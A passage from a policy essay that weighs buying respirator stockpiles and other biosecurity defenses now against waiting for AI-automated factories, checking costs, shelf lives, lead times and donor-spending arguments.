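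Cotra suggests that a foundation could protect itself by buying its own AI chips, renting them out in normal times and using them for defensive work in crunch time. It could also hold shares in chip companies, which would gain value if AI became expensive. Even with its own chips, the foundation would need an agreement with an AI company to run that company's latest models on them.

### What could close the gap or reverse the order

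Dangerous capabilities could come later than the table assumes if AI remains poor at the practical and creative parts of weapons work even as it gets very good at running factories. The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 and the results of the novice trial fit this possibility. So does the shortage of good feedback, since a company can't safely train an AI by testing weapons.

But the order could also be worse than the table assumes. Wiblin suggested that a specialized model might become very good at altering viruses before any general system has enough knowledge of medicine and society to work out countermeasures, and Cotra agreed that this could happen. Researchers already use AI to design viruses for medical purposes.

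Robotics could improve sooner than expected. Anthropic reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for its November models and said the models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These are a company's claims about its own product, and better test scores are still far from dependable factory work. Denain and Rivière also think the first large markets for robots will be logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, which don't require very dexterous hands. Packing respirators is that kind of work, so mask makers could be among the early buyers.

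Robotics would need a head start over dangerous capabilities, however. If it takes about three years to go from having capable robots to producing millions a year, capable robots would have to appear by the end of 2029 for production to reach that rate by the end of 2032. A breakthrough in 2031 would come too late for a danger in 2032, unless AI greatly shortened the time needed to build factories.

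AI companies have also begun to slow down voluntarily. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said the delay could last longer. The company is moving dozens of employees from building new models to security and monitoring.

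Six weeks is a small part of a gap of several years, and no agreement obliges other companies to wait. A negotiated slowdown could do far more, but Cotra expects obstacles. Companies that agreed to divide their computing power between safety and further progress might break competition law, and a government that required this would need inspectors with deep technical knowledge.

A slowdown in AI could also delay both dates. Suppose dangerous capabilities would arrive in 2030 and automated industry in 2034. If all AI stopped improving for two years, the dates would become 2032 and 2036, and the gap would still be four years. If only AI research and weapons-relevant skills stopped improving for two years, while robotics continued as before, the dates would be 2032 and 2034, and the gap would shrink to two years. This may be hard to achieve, because better general AI is one of the main reasons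 robots are improving.

Ordinary factories would keep working under either kind of slowdown. If a ministry placed a three-year order for masks in 2028, the last of them would arrive in 2031. That would be a year too late if the danger came in 2030, as in the original example, but a year early if it came in 2032.

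## Which defenses to start now and which to leave for later

Binder forecasts that an automated economy could double its output every year, but he also did research for a plan to stockpile respirators made in ordinary factories. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving, sets out that plan in *The Four Pillars* and says it relies heavily on work by his colleagues Binder and Adin Richards. The plan includes prices and a deadline, so a ministry can check the sums and compare the plan with waiting for automation.

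### The four-pillar plan

A germ has to enter the body to do harm and spread widely to cause a catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie reasons that barriers and detection can therefore work against unforeseen germs, while a vaccine protects only against the ones its designers had in mind. He groups the defenses into four "pillars."

| Pillar | Goal | Cost he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most critical workers have an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the US |
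| Clean buildings | Ordinary people can protect a building within two weeks, using a guidebook or an AI assistant and materials they have or can get from a stockpile | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Health authorities recognize any new germ at least a month before most of the world has caught it | Under $100 million a year |
| Medicines and vaccines | Scientists develop them once they know the germ | None |

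He thinks a concerted effort could achieve the first three goals by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Achieving them would give scientists and factories time to make the medicines and vaccines by helping to keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running.

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he chose the deadline partly because he thinks people can meet it. But he also said that people should be sprinting to reduce the risk of AI speeding up the making of biological weapons, even if the chance of that were only 10 percent.

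Studies estimate that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep essential services going in a very lethal pandemic, while everyone else stayed indoors. According to Snyder-Beattie, an elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $80, keeps for more than ten years in storage and can go six months without new filters. It typically lets through less than one particle in a hundred. If it has no valve for breathing out, it also filters the wearer's breath, so when two people both wear one, the number of particles passing between them falls about 10,000-fold (100 × 100). He thinks that might stop even the most contagious disease, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can breathe out.

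He assumes that people would wear the masks properly if infection meant certain death, and that they would have somewhere safe to eat and sleep without them. He is less confident about a germ that could survive in soil and dust. Outdoor workers would then have only the hundredfold protection of their own masks, because the germ would be coming from the ground and not from another person wearing a mask.

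Some biosecurity researchers think attackers have the advantage in biology. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, points out that a germ spreads by itself, while defenders have to manufacture and deliver billions of vaccine doses. Snyder-Beattie agrees that attackers have a large cost advantage over vaccine makers, but he argues that germs can't get through walls and good filters, and that defenders can afford enough of those to keep a country running. If he is right, cheap, simple defenses matter most in the first months.

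### Checking the sums

Thirty million respirators for $500 million is $16.67 each, which is below Snyder-Beattie's own price range. At $20 each, the same money buys 25 million. At $50, roughly what Wiblin paid for his, it buys 10 million, which is fewer than the lowest estimate of how many workers would need them.

| Price per respirator | 12 million workers | 30 million workers | 45 million workers |
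|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $60 million | $150 million | $225 million |
| $10 | $120 million | $300 million | $450 million |
| $20 | $240 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| $50 | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| $80 | $960 million | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |

So the plan needs cheaper masks, and there is some reason to expect them. Snyder-Beattie says some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he was reasonably confident of reaching $10. The mask he brought to the interview is molded as one piece of silicone, so its body needs no assembly. He suggested using food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone, dropping the logo, and fitting one central filter instead of two. At $10 each, even 45 million masks would cost $450 million, which is within the $500 million. But these are hopes for a redesigned respirator,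 which may need a new approval from NIOSH.

The billion-dollar total leaves more money for respirators. Two and a half years of detection and building research would cost up to $275 million, leaving at least $725 million, or about $24 each for 30 million respirators. However, the building money covers only developing and testing a guidebook, not installing lamps or filters in schools, so the total can't be compared with the cost of an air-cleaning program.

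The arithmetic behind the detection goal also roughly works. Snyder-Beattie assumes that infections double every three days and that health authorities spot the germ when 0.1 percent of people have been infected. After nine more doublings, or 27 days, about half the world would have been infected. That is very little time to make anything, but enough to deliver masks from a warehouse.

The cost of maintaining a respirator stockpile depends as much on shelf life as on price. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that current testing suggests respirators last 20 years, and that more tests would be useful. To keep 30 million respirators in date at $10 each, a government would have to replace 1.5 million a year for $15 million if they last 20 years, or 3 million a year for $30 million if they last ten. Storage and delivery would cost extra.

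### What governments and donors had bought by 2026

Most of the protective equipment in American stockpiles was still disposable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal emergency reserve, held about 540 million N95s in 2022. The federation counts roughly 50 million essential workers, so at one mask a day the reserve would last less than eleven days. Many states have been getting rid of the masks they bought in 2020 as the masks expire and the cost of storage becomes harder to justify.

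The federal government bought some reusable masks during the pandemic. *Dentec's Comfort-Air®Nx reusable N95 respirator contracted by U.S. government* (Canadian Manufacturing) describes a contract for 125,000 respirators and 500,000 replacement filters for health workers. The plan calls for 240 times as many respirators.

Progress on the plan was only partial. cwbakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's team, wrote in the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* that a grantee called ProEquip was working toward a stockpile and delivery system for US essential workers. The post still lists respirator stockpiles among the pressing gaps. Its goal is for three countries with a combined population of at least 500 million to have six months of protection for all their critical workers by the end of 2027. It also counts only about 160 people in the world working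 full-time on the most extreme biological risks.

No government seems to have taken up the idea on that scale. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two-to-three-year campaign to persuade a single country to fund a national stockpile for its critical workers. A campaign that started in late 2026 would win its first commitment around 2029, and the masks would arrive later.

Government funding is also unpredictable. BARDA, the US agency that funds the development of emergency medicines and equipment, supported the research behind the mask that Snyder-Beattie showed Wiblin. For the 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed cutting BARDA by $361 million, or about 36 percent, but Congress slightly increased its funding instead. A company deciding whether to build a mask production line for the government would have to allow for either a cut or continued funding.

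### Five ways to prepare

A government that wants to protect 30 million workers has five broad options. The table compares them using the 24-month program from earlier, in which funding, approval and tooling take six months each, production takes four and distribution takes two.

| Option | Rough cost | How long it keeps | Wait once an emergency begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of reusable respirators | $300–600 million | 10 to 20 years | 2 months, or days with a good delivery plan |
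| Standby production line | $75–200 million for 26 million N95s a month, plus yearly running costs | As long as the line keeps working | 6 months |
| Approved designs, standards and contracts | Mostly staff and laboratory time | Until the design or materials change | 12 months |
| Improvised measures | $5–10 million a year for research | Until something better replaces them | Days to weeks, with weaker protection |
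| Leaving the work to later AI | Nothing now | Doesn't apply | 15 months if factories are then ten times faster |

Only the stockpile and the improvised measures would help much in the first weeks. In *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*, the Center for Health Security expects early demand for respirators to far exceed both the national reserve and anything manufacturers could add by expanding. In 2020, a similar shortage fell hardest on workers outside hospitals. According to *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, by Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues, the CDC at first didn't recommend N95s for those workers because it wanted to save the respirators for health care. It changed its advice in May 2021.

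Spending in the last emergency is a guide to what a standby production line costs. ASPR lists two awards to 3M, of $75.2 million and $125.4 million, under a project to add 26 million N95s a month. The machines to form and weld that many masks would cost about $7 million at most, at the prices USITC reported in 2020. Presumably the rest of the money went on things like buildings, filter fabric and labor, so a factory can cost much more than its machines.

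Standby lines are also a poor fit for disposable masks. If 30 million workers each used one N95 a day, they would need 900 million a month, which would take about 35 lines the size of 3M's. Even at the smaller award, those lines would cost $2.6 billion, plus the cost of keeping them ready. Reusable masks need much less capacity, because each worker needs only one mask and a change of filters every six months. A line for reusable masks would work well alongside a stockpile, because the stored masks would protect critical workers at once and the line could then supply everyone else.

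Ordering masks after an emergency starts looks cheaper, but the government then has to wait for them along with other buyers. ASPR's *O&M Halyard* describes one such contract, for $29.3 million, that would enable the company to produce 130 million N95s, or about 23 cents a mask. The equivalent contract with Moldex, also listed by ASPR, comes to about 53 cents.

Approved designs and standards cost little and would save up to a year in the illustration, but progress on them has been slow. In the summer of 2026, more than six years after COVID-19 began, a standard for respirators for the general public was still in progress, and a committee of the National Academies (2026) had an update on it on its agenda. The same meeting took up respirators for children, who need their own design because their bodies differ from adults'. Manufacturers can't easily prepare a mask for the public until its requirements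 are settled.

The improvised measures are the least certain. One idea is to release triethylene glycol vapor, which kills germs in the air. American companies use the chemical to process natural gas, and Snyder-Beattie estimates they already make enough to treat all US industrial floor space and some homes around the clock. In 1940s tests, such vapors cut airborne germs by as much as 10,000-fold, but he thinks about 30-fold is realistic in ordinary buildings because fresh air carries the vapor away. He also told 80,000 Hours that how to deliver the vapor in an emergency had not yet been worked out.

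The other idea is to turn a bedroom into a clean room with fans, filters, blankets and tape. In rough first tests, Snyder-Beattie's colleagues cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold with only tape and towels. cwbakerlee's post sets a target of a 1,000-fold reduction, kept up for a week by households with no training. Families would also need a cheap sensor to check whether the room was working, and particle counters typically cost thousands of dollars. cwbakerlee warned in a comment that cheap sensors may struggle to measure very clean air at all.

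Leaving everything to AI would take the longest, because the ministry would start with no money, approval or contract. Moulange complains that the developers of many current AI tools for biology announce that a tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine makers want it, can get it, or can fit it into their work. He wants developers to give defenders early versions and to run randomized trials measuring how much the tools help them. AI's effect on a mask order would also depend on such trials, since an official who has never used the system is unlikely to trust it with a billion-dollar purchase.

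The advance paperwork is worth doing whether or not automated industry arrives on time, because it shortens the wait by twelve months with either today's factories or ones ten times faster.

### Applying the rule to each defense

Waiting for automation gets a defense built sooner only if automated production starts before an ordinary order would be filled. Suppose a government ordered 30 million respirators in December 2026 and received the last of them two years later. Automated production would have to be working by the end of 2028 to beat that date. Even in Denain and Rivière's scenario, where demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building the factories. The government should therefore order now, and it could still buy better respirators from automated factories in the 2030s.

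The same reasoning applies to other goods that keep well in storage. cwbakerlee lists food, in case a germ that also attacked crops made outdoor farming impossible for a year or more. People could grow food in other ways, such as algae in tanks, but even with fast factories the equipment would take time to build, and people would have to live on stored food until then.

The choice is less clear for spare transformers, since the wait is about three years and is mostly queuing. A utility that orders today joins the queue now and can use the spare for ordinary breakdowns if no attack comes. A country that needs hundreds of them might order some now, to a standard design, and leave the rest until automation has reached the transformer factories and the companies that equip them.

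Installing air cleaning in old buildings could take twenty years with today's methods. If automation arrived within several years, it would probably finish the job before those methods could, so most of the installation can wait. But some of the work has to start early to be useful to the machines later.

Safety studies come first, since they take as long as the exposure they measure. Snyder-Beattie considers glycol vapor extremely safe but wants more studies of people who breathe it for long periods. A two-year study that began in 2027 would finish in 2029. If researchers waited until a one-year crunch time to start the study, they would get the results after crunch time had ended, no matter how capable AI had become. The same is true of studies of ultraviolet lamps in occupied rooms.

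Agreeing on building standards also takes a long time, and without them every school board has to decide for itself what counts as clean air. Pilot sites would show what goes wrong in real ceilings. AI-directed installers could also be tried out there, and the records of their work could help train robots later.

The ministry should also install air cleaning in the most important buildings now. Snyder-Beattie suggested that in the worst case a power plant worker might be safest living at the plant. If so, the canteens and sleeping areas of power stations, waterworks and hospitals should come first, because workers would have to take off their masks there. These rooms are a tiny share of a country's floor space, and electricians could finish the work long before robots could work in old buildings.

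The early work on vaccine plants is to keep a few production lines in regular use. The three US standby sites failed in 2020 partly because they had too little regular work, and new plants left idle would have the same problem. cwbakerlee ranks medicines and vaccines below masks for now because they take a long time to develop, test and make, and because drug companies already spend heavily on them. Automated industry could add much of the production capacity later if regulators had already approved the basic manufacturing method.

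### The case against acting early

Stored goods expire, which is an argument against buying early. N95s that states bought in 2020 were expiring within a few years, and their straps can fail. Reusable masks last longer, though Snyder-Beattie's 20-year figure is partly an extrapolation, since the mask model hasn't existed that long. Regular testing can replace guesswork about whether stored masks still work. NIOSH's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* draws on tests of nearly 4,000 respirators from ten stockpile sites. These tests were part of the research that let the US send out masks past their expiry dates in 2020.

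The main problem with the national stockpile in that emergency was that it held too few masks for essential workers, Snyder-Beattie wrote in a correction to the transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview. In the interview he had focused on expired masks, which is how people often remember the emergency, but he wrote that most of the reports of broken straps came from private stockpiles. In March 2020, federal officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the respirators that health workers would need in a full-blown pandemic. A larger stock would have protected many more people, even with some bad straps.

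Goods can also become obsolete, which is a serious problem for medicines that work against only one disease. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government spent heavily on anthrax vaccine, and a congressional investigation found in 2021 that the vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade. Masks are a safer purchase because they filter particles of any kind, although a germ that survived outdoors might require better ones.

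Masks will probably get cheaper, too. Suppose a government buys 30 million in 2027 at $10 each, and automated factories sell them for $2 in 2033. Buying early will have cost an extra $240 million, or $40 million for each of the six years in which the government would otherwise have had no masks. For a country the size of the United States, that is a small amount to pay for protection.

The argument about money is harder to answer when the buyer is a foundation. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the case for donors doing most of their giving during the intelligence explosion. A donor who invests with AI in mind might plausibly see returns of 10 to 100 times by then, and money might buy a great deal of AI labor at that point. At a tenfold return, spending $300 million on masks today would leave $3 billion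 less for research later.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, argues that a large donor should give away 30 to 50 percent of the current budget by the end of 2029. It reports that MacAskill's draft estimate was that such a donor might give away 5 percent. One of its reasons for giving more by then is that charitable money will grow faster than AI investments, as people who already own AI shares become donors. A given grant would then matter less later, because many others would be giving too.

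The respirator plan may be affordable on either view. By the end of 2029, a donor with $10 billion to give would spend 5%, or $500 million, at MacAskill's rate, enough for the whole plan, and $3 to 5 billion at Manifund's. The 5% also has to cover every other urgent cause, so a donor who agreed with MacAskill might fund only part of the plan. But even if investing the money first multiplied it tenfold, it couldn't buy ten times as much protection from masks, because 30 million workers don't need 300 million respirators. Saved money also won't protect those workers if the pandemic comes before the donor spends it. And governments, which would have to pay for most large stockpiles, don't usually choose between buying masks and buying AI shares.

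A stockpile can also fall into neglect because governments and donors lose interest in it between emergencies. Project N95, a charity that vetted, sold and donated more than 42 million pieces of protective equipment during the pandemic, showed that a private group can get equipment to people on a large scale, but it has since wound down.

A stock of reusable masks that lasts 20 years can survive several governments that neglect it. BlueDot Impact wants the stock to rotate, so that older masks are used before they expire and new ones replace them. This is easy for N95s, which hospitals use every day. It would be harder for reusable elastomeric respirators, which Snyder-Beattie says health workers dislike because they look alarming, muffle speech and collect moisture inside. Industrial employers already use them and might take the older stock, though 1.5 to 3 million a year may be more than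 they want.

Some countries keep up physical defenses for decades. Snyder-Beattie notes that Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, built to keep out biological and chemical threats as well as bombs. Both countries made the shelters part of ordinary civil defense, so their upkeep doesn't depend on an official remembering the last pandemic. A mask stockpile would be safer with a similar permanent budget. A ministry that can't get that funding should probably give many of the masks directly to power companies, waterworks and hospitals.

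### How Binder's two views fit together

AI Frontiers describes Damon Binder as investigating existential risks from both biology and advanced AI. His essay on the industrial explosion doesn't mention respirators, but by his own figures, his forecast is compatible with a plan to buy them now.

In the first years of the boom Binder describes, prices would rise and total output would grow slowly, so it would be a bad time for a government to buy masks. He also warns that abundance wouldn't follow immediately, since giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standards would take more than ten times today's physical output.

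If the 20-year estimate is right, respirators bought in 2027 would last until 2047, covering most of the time between his two possible dates for AGI, 2030 and 2050. If they last only ten years and AGI arrives in 2050, the government would have to replace the whole stock twice, which would cost another $600 million at $10 a mask.
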